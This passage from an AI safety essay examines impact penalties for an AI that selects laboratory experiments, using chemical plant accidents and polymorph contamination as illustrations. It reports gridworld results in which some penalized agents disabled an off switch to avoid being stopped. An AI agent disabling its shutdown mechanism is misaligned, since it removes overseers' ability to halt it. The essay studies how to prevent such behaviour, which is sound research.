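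An idle installation is not always inert either. In 2002, a distillation column exploded at First Chemical Corporation in Pascagoula, Mississippi, five weeks after the company had shut it down. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigations of Incidents during Startups and Shutdowns* reports that people thought the column was isolated and in standby. It still held 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, and steam leaking through manual valves kept heating the chemical until it decomposed in a runaway reaction. The board advises operators to keep monitoring temperature and pressure in equipment on standby. A selector whose model assumes that an idle bench stays as it is would miss this kind of change and get both the baseline and the forecast wrong.

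### When stopping is dangerous

Lindner and colleagues argue that inaction baselines are not always safe. In their example, an AI system is driving a car on a highway, and doing nothing probably leads to a crash. The stepwise inaction baseline is especially prone to this problem because it starts from the previous moment, when the car was already moving. The plain inaction baseline has the same problem if the system took over from a human driver mid-journey. A selector that only picks the next experiment for a bench at rest mostly avoids the problem, but a system still faces it if it can also intervene during a run or if it takes over a bench with a reaction in progress.

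A chemical accident shows how this can happen. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) describes an explosion in Jacksonville, Florida, on December 19, 2007. Despite its name, T2 was running a human-operated production plant. It made a gasoline additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor, which exploded during the company's 175th batch.

In the first step of the process, sodium metal melted and reacted with an organic compound, which gives off heat. The operators heated the mixture to start the reaction and were supposed to turn the heating off at about 149°C, after which the reaction's own heat would keep warming the mixture. At about 182°C the control system was supposed to start injecting water into a jacket around the reactor. That day the temperature kept climbing. At 1:23 pm the operator had a colleague call the owners about a cooling problem, and at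 1:33 pm the reactor burst. The explosion killed four people and injured 32. The board concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause.

Its laboratory tests showed that the last few degrees mattered so much because a second, more energetic reaction between the sodium and the solvent began above about 199°C. The temperature in the sealed test cells then rose by about 1,300°C per minute, and the cells burst. Hardly any ordinary command could have rescued the reactor at that point, so the safe time to act was earlier, while the wanted reaction was still the only one.

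Suppose an impact penalty is applied to the command "open the cooling valve" at 182°C, with "send no command" as the no-op. In the inaction rollout, nobody cools the reactor and the plant explodes. A measure that counts only losses would give every command a penalty of zero, because no command leaves the plant worse off than the explosion would, so it provides no protection when it would be most useful. A measure that counts any change would discourage the rescue by giving the largest penalty to the command that saves the plant, because an intact plant is very different from a destroyed one.

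A small reactor has more wall area relative to its contents than a large one and loses heat faster, so leaving it alone may be safe when leaving a large one alone is not. Dangerous inaction is therefore rarer at the bench, but a no-op found safe at one scale has to be checked again at the next. T2's chemist ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor, which sometimes needed heating and never needed cooling. Three of T2's first ten full-size batches, including the very first, produced unexpected heat.

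Automated laboratories already have to define what stopping means, and they usually do so in software. In the laboratory that *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes, the system marks every unfinished run as failed after a stop or a crash. If the process terminated mid-campaign, the system puts the robot into an error state on restart instead of resuming the work. This is a sensible way to keep accurate records, but marking a run as failed does not cool a vial or stop the reaction inside it.

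A robot standing still can also leave an existing hazard in place, including one it caused, such as a dropped vial. *PREVENT* (2025), which deals with mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, warns that spills, broken glass and contaminated gloves can lead to toxic exposure, fire or explosion if nobody attends to them. The robots' usual navigation and force sensors may miss a small spill or a dropped vial.

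### A scripted shutdown as the baseline

If inaction isn't safe, Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing it with a policy that experts know to be safe, though they add that designing one can take a long time and is not always feasible. For an exothermic reaction, the policy might stop the feed, open the coolant fully, vent the vessel early and wait for the temperature to fall before switching anything off. The deviation would then measure how much worse the proposed action leaves the laboratory than this controlled stop would.

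Process engineers have long had a definition of where such a script should end. IEC (2003), an international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, defines a safe state as the state of the process when safety is achieved. According to the standard, a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states on the way, and sometimes "a safe state exists only so long as the process is continuously controlled," possibly for an indefinite period. In those cases the script cannot end with everything switched off, so the baseline has to include a controller that keeps working.

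The T2 case shows what a good script would have needed. Under earlier versions of the plant's procedures, operators were to fully open the water supply valve and the manual bypass if cooling failed. The version in use in 2007 had no instructions for a cooling failure. Even the older instructions might not have been enough, because the cooling system had no redundancy and opening the valves would not have helped if the supply pipe was blocked. The site had a backup store of water, but the operator couldn't use it at short notice. A simulation that assumes the script works would therefore produce a safe baseline that the real plant could not have reached.

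The larger obstacle was T2's lack of knowledge. The board concluded that the root cause was T2's failure to recognize the runaway hazard of its own process. One of the company's design consultants had identified the need for a hazard and operability study, a systematic review of how a process can go wrong, but the board found no evidence that T2 ever did one. The reactor also had a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts to release pressure, which T2 had set at 400 pounds per square inch. The board judged that a disk set at 75 would probably have relieved the first reaction in time. A disk set at 400, whatever its size, was unlikely to prevent failure once the second reaction had begun. People who did not expect a second reaction would have written a shutdown script with the same flaw.

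This weakens the case for a scripted baseline more generally. If the baseline is safe only when experts have already found the hazards of stopping, then designers again have to list hazards in advance, including for the most energetic experiments, where a mistake does the most harm. This list is shorter than a full list of side effects because it covers only the ways stopping can go wrong. A chemist can probably write it in an afternoon for a familiar reaction at a familiar scale, but the data needed to write it for a new reaction proposed by an AI system may not exist.

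Shutting down has dangers too. The safety board's digest cites a 2010 study of oil refining in which half of process safety incidents happened during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. It also cites an industry body's estimate that incidents are five times as frequent during startup as during normal operation. The 2018 explosion at the Husky Energy refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, happened during a scheduled maintenance shutdown, as Safety+Health's *CSB video on refinery explosion highlights hazards of transient operations* reported. These are large continuous plants, unlike a laboratory bench that starts and stops several times a day, but a laboratory still should not assume that its "safe" shutdown script is free of risk.

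If the baseline script does a lot of damage, the penalty does not count the same damage when an action causes it. Suppose quenching tonight's reaction would waste the last of a precursor that 2 of the 20 materials require. If the baseline is quenching, an action that wastes the same precursor has a deviation of zero. If the baseline is finishing the run, and the run would have left some of the precursor, the same waste has a penalty of 5 × 2/20 = 0.5.

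The right way to stop also depends on the current state of the equipment. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives the example of a centrifuge, where the hazard depends on whether the rotor is sealed and what is spinning in it, and typical device software reports neither. Handing a sample from one machine to another, or to a person, may require a cooling period or a temperature check even when the code is correct. A usable shutdown is therefore a set of rules based on the laboratory's current state, and someone has to revise them whenever the equipment changes.

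These drawbacks are a reason not to use the penalty in emergencies. Those can be left to a "protection layer", the IEC's term for any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. For example, a temperature switch can open the coolant valve without any estimate of impact. For decisions in the middle of a normal run, such as whether to extend the heating by an hour, the selector can treat completing the approved protocol, including the quench and the wash, as its no-op. That baseline stops making sense when the run is going wrong, but by then the protection layer should have taken over. Scripted shutdowns are still worth writing for a few energetic procedures, because the laboratory needs them whether or not it uses an impact penalty.

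### Background drift

The outcome of even a safe no-op is hard to predict, because a laboratory changes whether or not anyone runs the proposed experiment. Solvent evaporates from open bottles, the ventilation slows at night, and people in the next bay keep working. The selector has to separate these changes from the effect of the experiment.

Ecologists face the same difficulty when they want to know what a new discharge does to a river, since fish populations rise and fall anyway. They usually use a before-after-control-impact design. They measure the affected site and a similar unaffected site, the control, before and after the discharge begins. They then subtract the change at the control site from the change at the affected site.

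A hypothetical laboratory uses the simplest version, with one experimental bay and one control bay. It measures solvent vapor in each bay once before the run and once after, in parts per million (ppm).

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental bay | 30 | 52 | +22 |
| Control bay | 31 | 46 | +15 |

The estimated effect of the experiment is 22 − 15 = 7 ppm. Judging by the control bay, the other 15 ppm would have occurred anyway. Comparing only the two later readings would give 6 ppm, because the control bay started 1 ppm higher.

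The correction can determine whether an experiment runs. Suppose the selector learned the effects of experiments from readings taken before and after each run, and treats vapor in an idle bay as constant. It will then count all 22 ppm as an effect of the experiment. At 0.02 per ppm, the penalty is 0.44, which lowers an experiment's score from 0.40 to −0.04, below the score for idling. With the drift removed, the penalty is 0.14 and the experiment's score is 0.26.

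The estimate depends on the control bay. Stewart-Oaten and co-authors, who set out the reasoning in 1986, wanted a control site far enough from the discharge to be largely unaffected by it, yet close enough to share the same weather and other natural influences. Two bays in one room share the same background conditions, but contamination may also drift between them through the air. If 4 of the 15 ppm in the control bay came from the experiment, the real background rise was 11 ppm, and the experiment's effect was also 11 ppm, not the estimated 7. Seed crystals are a worse problem, because if experiment B spreads them evenly through both bays, the two bays lose the same materials and the estimated effect is zero. The design is weakest at detecting contamination that travels, which is one of the side effects a laboratory would most like to catch.

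It also assumes that background changes add the same amount at both sites. This hardly matters when the bays start at similar levels. If the control bay had started at 10 ppm and risen to 15, subtraction would give an effect of 22 − 5 = 17 ppm. But if vapor tends to grow in proportion to its starting level, the experimental bay would have gone from 30 to 45 without the experiment, and the effect is again 7. Stewart-Oaten and co-authors discuss transforming the data for such cases, and taking logarithms is a common choice for proportional growth. They also warn that the design is unsuitable where local events give the two sites different long-term trends. A colleague starting a month of solvent extractions in the control bay would be such an event.

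A single pair of readings cannot show whether 7 ppm is more than chance. The design requires repeated samples over time with independent errors, so ten readings taken in the same minute add little information beyond the first. *Cautions on using the Before-After-Control-Impact design in environmental effects monitoring programs*, which draws on nine years of results from one experiment, describes the design as optimal if researchers know when and where the impact occurs and have enough earlier data. A laboratory's robots log the exact time and place, but earlier data may be harder to get on a bench where the equipment changes every few weeks.

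All of this happens after the experiment, but the selector needs a forecast beforehand. Some laboratories already simulate runs in advance. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a digital twin, a software model of the laboratory, that checks each protocol before the robots start and rejects those that break encoded limits, such as a container's capacity or a list of chemicals that must not mix. An impact penalty would need a second simulation, without the experiment, that includes drift. A twin built to prevent collisions and bad mixtures may not model vapor building up in an idle bay.

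Control bays can test the second simulation. Judging by the control bays in the example, the experimental bay would have reached 30 + 15 = 45 ppm without the experiment. Suppose the selector had forecast 52 ppm with the experiment and 38 without it. Its forecast for the run was exactly right, so an ordinary accuracy check would find no error. But it predicted an effect of 14 ppm instead of 7, which made the penalty twice what it should have been. Without a control, nobody would have noticed, because the laboratory cannot directly measure what the bay would have reached without the experiment. If the idle forecast is repeatedly too low, the laboratory can correct it for future experiments. It can also leave the bay idle on randomly chosen days and compare the forecast with what happens, though this means losing some work. Neither check helps with the first experiment of a new kind, or with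 a change that no instrument records.

Some changes are too sensitive to small disturbances to forecast in detail. A passing robot may change the minute at which a solution crystallizes. Lindner and colleagues warn that in such environments the state after any action will differ greatly from the state after inaction, so the system either does nothing or needs a penalty weight λ so small that the penalty no longer prevents real harm either. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, instead of a single predicted history for each, removes much of this noise.

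### Comparators for genetically modified crops

For field trials of genetically modified plants, European regulators chose a conventional crop as the no-op rather than an empty field. Under guidance that the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) adopted in April 2011, this comparator must have a history of safe use, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute. The laboratory equivalent is a routine run with a good record. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 503/2013* (2013) likewise calls for comparing the modified plant's composition and visible traits with those of its conventional counterpart, and the results help determine whether further studies are necessary.

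The 2011 guidance combines a test of difference, which checks whether the modified plant differs from its comparator, with a test of equivalence, which checks whether its characteristics fall within the range of natural variation among conventional crops. A laboratory could use the second test for its control bays. If routine runs add between 3 and 10 ppm of vapor beyond the background, an experiment that adds 7 ppm differs from an idle bench but is ordinary for that laboratory. The condition about safe use matters here because the small losses from routine runs add up over a long campaign, and an equivalent experiment would add to the total.

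The choice of comparator can also be contentious. Christoph Then (2011), in *Testbiotech comment on Selection of Comparators for risk assessment*, objected that industry and the International Life Sciences Institute had largely developed EFSA's comparative approach. Whether or not that made the approach worse, the same worry applies to a laboratory where the group that wants an experiment also chooses the routine run it is compared with. Choosing a messy routine run would lower the penalty, so somebody outside the group should choose the run before the selector calculates any scores.

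## Relative reachability: counting the options an experiment removes

After choosing a baseline, a laboratory still needs a deviation measure. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how many options a change takes away, regardless of the change's physical size. Adding up physical changes instead doesn't work. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument about an AI system whose work pushes the Earth very slightly off balance, so that the planets' orbits shift over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, that shift would far outweigh the death of everyone alive.

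### Reachability and unreachability

The reachability of a state y from a state x is a number between 0 and 1:

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N].

N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y under a policy π, and E is the average over chance. The maximum means R assumes the system follows the best policy for reaching y. The discount factor γ_r sets how much each step of delay lowers R, and is separate from the γ that discounts later moments of an inaction rollout. If y is the present state, N is 0 and R is 1. If the best route takes 10 steps and γ_r is 0.99, R is about 0.90. If there is no route, N is infinite and R is 0.

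When γ_r is 1, delay does not reduce reachability. Krakovna and colleagues prove that R is then the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. If success is certain, a crystal that takes an hour to grow and one that takes a year both have an undiscounted reachability of 1.

The simplest deviation measure built on this is unreachability, which is 1 − R(resulting state; baseline state). It gives every irreversible change the maximum deviation of 1, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. This makes it unusable in a laboratory. Suppose experiments A and B each use up a little of an irreplaceable reagent. Both have a deviation of 1, and their scores become 0.6 − λ and 0.9 − λ. B scores higher at every penalty weight λ, so the selector never chooses A, and once λ passes 0.9 it runs neither experiment.

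Krakovna and colleagues tested for the flaw in the box world, a gridworld in which a box stands between the agent and a goal worth 50 points. The agent loses a point with each move. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer path pushes the box to the right, and the agent could later push it back. But doing so would leave the agent on the other side of the box, so neither path lets it restore the exact starting state. Unreachability therefore gave both paths a deviation of 1, and the agent took the short one. It scored 0 under all three baselines, the same as an agent with no penalty.

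Relative reachability scored close to 1 under all three. It penalized the corner more heavily because once the box is in a corner, every arrangement with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable. This is better evidence than the sushi and vase worlds provide because an agent without a penalty does cause the harm here, but the researchers again tuned the penalty weight.

### The formula

Relative reachability compares how reachable every state is from the resulting state x and from the baseline b:

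d(x; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; s) − R(x; s), 0).

The sum runs over all states s in a set S, which contains |S| states. For each s, the formula subtracts the reachability after the experiment from the reachability in the baseline. Taking the maximum of this difference and 0 keeps losses and discards gains, so a newly opened option can't offset a closed one. Dividing by |S| gives the average loss.

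A penalty that ignores gains in reachability may not stop an agent from disabling its off switch. In another gridworld, with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled an off switch that would have stopped them short of the goal, while agents penalized for any change in reachability left it alone. But penalizing any change also discourages improvements, and a selector that only ranks experiments has no access to an off switch, so counting only losses seems the better choice here.

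Krakovna and colleagues work through a room with two vases, which has four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the intact room, all four are reachable. Once the first vase breaks, only two are, so the deviation is 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both leaves one state and gives 0.75. With more vases, each break still halves the number of reachable states, so k breaks give a deviation of 1 − (1/2)^k. Breaking a hundred vases gives a deviation of almost exactly 1, so relative reachability penalizes it only about twice as much as breaking one.

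The cause is that S contains every combination of broken and intact vases. For the crystallization bench, it works better to let S be a list of 20 targets, each of the form "the bench has made a batch of this material." Without discounting, all 20 have a reachability of 1 from the idle bench. Experiment A leaves them there, so its deviation is 0. Experiment B's 30% chance of ruining 5 of them lowers their reachability from 1 to 0.7. As before, its deviation is

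5 × (1 − 0.7) / 20 = 0.075,

and it loses its lead over A once λ exceeds 4. If S instead held every combination of available and lost materials, losing five would give 1 − (1/2)^5, about 0.97, and B's expected deviation would be about 0.29. Losing a single material would already cost 0.5.

The calculation averages reachability over the possible outcomes before it calculates losses. This makes no difference for B, but it can hide a risk. Suppose a cell culture has a 50% chance of surviving the week, and an experiment is equally likely to save it or kill it. The average reachability stays at 0.5, so the loss is zero. Calculating the loss for each outcome and then averaging gives 0.25 for that culture. A laboratory that wants a cautious backstop should use the second method.

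### Disappearing polymorphs

Experiment B is fictional, but chemists know its hazard well. Many compounds can crystallize in different arrangements, called polymorphs. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015) describes cases in which chemists had made a crystal form at least once and then found that the same procedure gave a different one. The paper attributes this to unintentional seeding. A speck of crystal too small to see could contain up to ten billion seeds of the new form, and laboratory air carries dust of whatever people have handled there. In the 1995 review that this paper updates, Dunitz and Bernstein conceded that nobody had directly observed such seeds. Bučar and colleagues add that many compounds show no such effect and that chemists have to study each one individually.

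Abbott Laboratories began selling the AIDS drug ritonavir in 1996, in capsules based on form I, the only crystal form then known. In 1998 a less soluble form, form II, appeared in the capsules, and they failed their dissolution tests. Within five or six weeks, by the company's account, form II had contaminated every place the product was. One part per million was enough to seed a solution, and laboratories that had received form II could no longer make form I. Abbott withdrew the capsules and had a reformulated product approved in 1999, after losing an estimated $250 million or more in revenue. The first seed may have been a breakdown product of the drug whose molecules resemble the shape ritonavir takes in form II. All of this could happen without exceeding a limit on temperature, pressure or toxic reagents.

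Ranitidine, an ulcer drug, shows that reachability also depends on where the chemist works. A new form appeared in a pilot-plant batch at Glaxo on April 15, 1980, and within a few batches the plant could no longer make the old one. Years later, competitors who followed the original recipe almost always got the new form too, and one of them argued in court that the old form had never existed. For the 1993 trial, two researchers at Oxford prepared the starting material from scratch, followed the recipe and got the old form three times.

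### Why discounting matters

Dunitz and Bernstein insisted at the end of their review that a lost form can always be made again, given the right conditions. Later evidence supports them. Chemists eventually crystallized form I of ritonavir in laboratories that had been exposed to form II. Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024) recovered it by grinding the drug in a ball mill under carefully designed conditions, as described in *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*. *Influence of Solvent Selection on the Crystallizability and Polymorphic Selectivity* reports making form I from form II material by rapid cooling in four solvents.

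If a lost form can always be recovered eventually, its undiscounted reachability never falls below 1, and experiment B has a deviation of 0. Under this measure, there would have been no penalty for the contamination at Abbott. Discounted reachability accounts for how long recovery takes. The table gives B's deviation for different recovery times, assuming that each material normally takes 2 days to make, one step is one day, and γ_r is 0.99.

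| Days needed to make a lost material again | B's deviation, undiscounted | B's deviation, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 0.032 |
| 300 | 0 | 0.070 |
| Never | 0.075 | 0.074 |

Discounting also penalizes ordinary delays. If A leaves glassware that takes a day to clean, all 20 materials take 3 days instead of 2, and A's deviation rises from 0 to about 0.010. That seems fair, since the laboratory does lose a day. But the weight of a short delay relative to a long loss depends heavily on γ_r. At 0.9 per day, the day of cleaning adds 0.081 to the deviation, while a 30% risk of losing five materials for two months adds only 0.061. The penalty would then favour an experiment that risks contaminating the bench over one that leaves glassware to clean. For losses that last months, γ_r has to be close to 1 per day but below it.

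Discounting penalizes reversible changes, so it needs the stepwise inaction baseline to avoid offsetting. A selector that compares one experiment with an idle bench already uses that baseline. Krakovna and colleagues also note that discounting accounts for the time it takes to reach a state but not for the other resources required. For example, recovering a crystal form in a month may take one student or an entire department. A laboratory could allow for this by counting steps in days of labour, so that a recovery needing the whole department takes many more steps.

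### Choosing what to count

Exact relative reachability requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other. In the gridworlds, Krakovna and colleagues built a table of these values from experience, starting with all states unreachable from one another and adding or shortening routes as the agent moved. They say that the exact method isn't tractable in anything more complex. A bench with 20 stock bottles, each recorded at one of 10 levels, has 10^20 states even without counting the instruments, and the table needs an entry for every pair of states. The table also omits untried routes, so it would err on the side of caution and list a lost crystal form as unrecoverable if the laboratory had never recovered it.

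They suggest using a set of representative states instead, and the 20 materials are such a set. Someone has to write it, so the complaint about lists applies here too. But a list of things worth keeping is much easier to write than a list of ways to lose them. In 1996 Abbott could have named form I as something to keep, even though it could not have named form II as a hazard because nobody knew that it existed.

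The selector would still have had to predict the loss. *The Relevance of Crystal Forms in the Pharmaceutical Field* argues that nobody could have predicted the crystallization of form II, and a model trained on Abbott's records before 1998 would presumably have estimated the risk as zero. A short list also leaves out anything the laboratory hasn't yet thought of wanting. When chemists later ran about 2,000 crystallizations of ritonavir, they found three more forms.

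Exact targets also cause problems, because a lab that cannot reproduce a batch at 99.0% purity may still manage 98.8%. Krakovna and colleagues propose a version that gives partial credit for similar states. A state at distance δ from the target counts as e^(−δ), so a near miss with δ = 0.1 counts as about 0.90. Chemists would have to define the distance, since a small difference in purity may be trivial in a pigment but disqualifying in a drug.

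The plain average treats all targets as equally important. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, perhaps learned from human feedback. If the five materials at risk accounted for half of the bench's useful work, B's undiscounted deviation would double to 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Lindner and colleagues argue that some value judgment is unavoidable here and that how to specify it remains an open problem. They also object that a penalty doesn't encourage unexpected benefits. The new form of ranitidine, for instance, was easier to filter and dry, and became the world's best-selling drug. Relative reachability would have penalized the loss of the old form and given no credit for the new one. That credit should come from the experiment's score, but the score can't include a benefit nobody expected.

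Every experiment also consumes something. If S contains complete states, each millilitre of solvent used makes every state with a fuller bottle unreachable, unless somebody can refill it. Whether the loss is permanent depends on whose actions the policy π may include. Robots can't buy solvent, so the loss is permanent if only their actions count. If placing an order counts as an action, the bottle is full again within a week and the deviation almost disappears. Including the staff's routine work seems right, because what matters is what the laboratory can do with its staff.

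When the targets are materials, the penalty has the opposite problem and can register consumption too late. Suppose the bench has enough of an irreplaceable precursor for ten batches. Nine experiments could each use one batch's worth without penalty, because the bench could still make a batch afterwards. The tenth would incur the whole penalty. Adding targets such as "make five more batches of this material" would spread the penalty across more experiments, but it would also make the list of targets longer.

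### Counting future tasks

The future-tasks method, which Krakovna and colleagues published in 2020, derives much the same measure from a reason to care about side effects: people may want to do something else in the same place later. The method draws a hypothetical next task, such as reaching a particular state, and rewards the agent for how quickly it could finish that task from where it now stands. To prevent interference, it imagines a second agent that starts from the baseline state and pursues the same task. If the real agent needs n steps and the imagined one needs n′, the reward is γ^max(n, n′), so the agent gains nothing by beating the baseline. When outcomes are certain, the reward it forgoes is

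γ^n′ − γ^max(n, n′) = max(γ^n′ − γ^n, 0),

which is the term that relative reachability adds up. In worlds without chance, the two methods therefore create the same incentives.

The paper's experiments give evidence about how the method scales. The exact version kept separate values for each possible goal. A learned version used a small neural network to estimate the value of any goal from any starting state. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode with the inaction baseline. In the last two worlds, the agent collects coins with boxes in its way.

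| World | No penalty | Exact method | Learned method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Two boxes and two coins | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Three boxes and three coins | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

Three boxes in a small grid were too many for the exact method. The learned method still ran, but about a third of the side effects remained. It did worse with each added box, and a laboratory contains many more objects that can be misplaced.

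The future-tasks view still suggests a practical way to choose targets and weights. The paper draws future tasks uniformly from all possible states, but a laboratory could base them on its order book, standing protocols and past requests. If a third of its requests are for one material, that material gets a third of the weight. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) does something similar for robots that handle successive tasks in the same place. It adds the expected cost of later tasks to the cost of the current one. In one of its examples, a planner that considers only the current task puts a block where a later task needs the space, so the robot has to move it again. The anticipatory planner moves the block out of the way at the start, at a small extra cost. Weighting tasks by expected demand handles foreseeable work well, but the laboratory would need to reserve some weight for less likely tasks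 to cover work that nobody has requested yet.

### Learning what is reversible

A laboratory with no complete model of its bench might try to learn from its own records which changes are reversible. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) proposes learning this from the order of events. The change between two events is probably reversible if they occur in either order about equally often, and probably irreversible if one always comes first. The method needs only an unlabeled, timestamped log, which an automated laboratory already keeps.

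But the log reflects the robots' habits as well as what is physically possible. If the robots always calibrate a balance before weighing, a model trained on the log could wrongly classify calibration after weighing as impossible. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025) note in *Learning to Undo* that the classifier can overfit in this way to the policy that produced the data, and that it misses ways of returning to an earlier state that take longer than its fixed time window.

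Their simpler replacement records whether the agent returns to the state it left within K steps of each action. The result, 1 or 0, updates a running estimate Φ of how reversible that action is in that state, and the agent receives a penalty of λ(1 − Φ). In a standard gridworld with a cliff, the full method cut falls by more than 99.8%. But the researchers credit most of the gain to a second component, a rollback that returns the agent to its previous state after a bad move, and a laboratory can't roll back the contamination of a glovebox. The estimate would also transfer badly. Reachability concerns whether the agent could go back, but Φ records only whether it did, so an action looks irreversible if nobody has reversed it. And because every run uses up stocks, a bench never returns to exactly the same state, so Φ would fall toward 0 for every experiment.

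People can supply some of the missing labels with little effort. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses the fact that once a system has entered an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too. An expert can therefore find the turning point by checking the middle of the record, then the middle of whichever half contains it, and so on. For a campaign of 200 experiments, this takes about eight checks. The laboratory would need samples or detailed records from each stage, because the bench will have changed by the time the expert judges its earlier states.

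The most thorough test so far is *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, September 2026), which uses robot tasks in five physics simulators with an adjustable setting for how easily a mistake becomes permanent. It checks whether a state is recoverable by saving the simulation, trying a range of recovery routines and then restoring the saved state. The paper also points out that learning from the order of events can miss permanent losses. An object lying on the floor out of the robot's reach looks the same from one moment to the next, so the order doesn't show whether it is at rest or lost. Learning from order would also miss the harm in a lab bench that stays contaminated.

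The learned estimator predicted well when trained on the program's labels. In a task where a robot arm pushes a cube near the edge of a table, it scored between 0.976 and 0.996 at all but the easiest setting, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at one of the harder settings, about 95% of runs ended with the cube lost, with or without a safety system that acted on the predictions, because the arm could not get in front of a sliding cube. An experiment selector can act on a prediction before anything starts to move, so it is better placed than the arm to prevent a loss.

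The bench has far less training data. Irreversible failures make up 28.3% of the 44.9 million transitions in Shaik and Venkataraman's dataset, while a well-run laboratory might record a handful in a year. The bench also can't save its state, attempt a recovery and then restore the original, which Shaik and Venkataraman acknowledge is possible only in simulation. Estimators that worked from camera images failed to transfer between very different kinds of task, so a model trained on falling cubes is unlikely to recognize stray seed crystals. The bench can test reachability directly by remaking one of its 20 materials each week, but each test uses up reagents, and losing the ability to make a material could go unnoticed for up to 20 weeks.

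## Attainable utility preservation: measuring change through other goals

Relative reachability measures whether the bench can still make a material, but not how well. If contamination halves a reaction's yield, the material is still reachable, so the deviation may be close to zero. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) covers this case because it measures how well the system could still pursue other goals. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the method and treats relative reachability as a special case in which each goal is to be in a particular state.

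### The penalty and its scale

The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which the system uses only to measure impact. For auxiliary goal i, let Q_i(s, a) be the total discounted reward the system could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i alone, as well as possible. With ∅ standing for the no-op, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

where the sum runs over all the auxiliary goals. Both terms start from the present state, so this is a stepwise inaction baseline. The vertical bars make gains count as much as losses.

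The size of this sum depends on the units the designer happened to choose. Multiplying every goal's rewards by ten would not change how to pursue them, but it would multiply the penalty by ten. AUP therefore divides by the total value the system could attain after doing nothing:

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

The adjusted reward for an action is

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

An action that wiped out every auxiliary goal would have a scaled penalty of 1, which makes λ easier to interpret. If experiments score between 0 and 1 and λ = 5, any experiment that destroys more than a fifth of the total attainable value ranks below idling.

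The scaled penalty shrinks if the designer adds points to every goal, even though the experiment's effect stays the same. Suppose an experiment removes 3 points from a total of 24, for a scaled penalty of 0.125. If the designer had added 100 points to each of three goals, the total would be 324 and the same loss would give a penalty of less than 0.01. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty of some mild action instead, which removes this problem. In a laboratory, the mild action could be a routine wash.

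### Why unrelated goals might help

The argument for AUP assumes that designers may have given the system the wrong goal. They can correct it later, but the correction is useless if the system has already destroyed something the right goal requires. Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment. The equipment could have made many kinds of widget, so losing it interferes with many goals. An action that interferes with many goals probably interferes with the correct one too, even if nobody knows what that goal is or includes it in the auxiliary set.

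This works only if the attainable values of different goals tend to rise and fall together. Suppose an experiment has left the bench unable to make 5 of its 20 materials, and each auxiliary goal assigns the materials random prices. If the goal is to earn as much as possible by making one batch of everything, its attainable value falls whatever the prices are, so a single goal is enough to show the damage. If the goal is to make only the most expensive material, it shows the damage only when that material is among the five, a one in four chance. With five such goals, the damage would go undetected 24% of the time, and with thirty, about once in 5,600 times. A laboratory therefore needs fewer auxiliary goals if they depend on the same equipment and stocks.

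### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP with goals that contained no information about side effects. Each of 30 auxiliary goals gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent learned the attainable values by tabular Q-learning over 6,000 episodes. Planning agents with a perfect model then used those values to look nine steps ahead. Finishing the task earned 1 point, and a side effect subtracted 2 points, a deduction the agent could not observe.

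Options and Offset resemble the earlier box and vase worlds. In Interference, which resembles the sushi world, the agent should let a pallet reach a person. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path. In Correction, an off switch stops the agent after two steps unless the agent disables it. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome in each world.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
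|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP without planning | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

AUP without planning failed in Correction because the effect of the switch is delayed. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point per step, with a discount factor of 0.996. Disabling the switch now makes 250 points attainable. Doing nothing for one step and then disabling it still makes 249 attainable, so the penalty is only 1. The planning agent uses inaction rollouts, which include the shutdown, so it receives a large penalty for disabling the switch.

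The comparison with relative reachability favours AUP less than it seems to. The relative reachability agent used the inaction baseline and penalized only losses, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalized any change. Its failures are therefore evidence about those two choices, but not much evidence about whether random goals measure impact better than reachable states do.

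The researchers also varied the number of auxiliary goals in the Options world and found that five were enough to discourage side effects. They argue that if attainable values were unrelated, we would expect to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to do this. The result supports their argument that the values are related, but in a small grid almost every goal requires the agent to move through the same few squares. Laboratory goals may have less in common. For example, contamination that ruins one family of crystals may have no effect on a study of polymers at the same bench.

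### SafeLife

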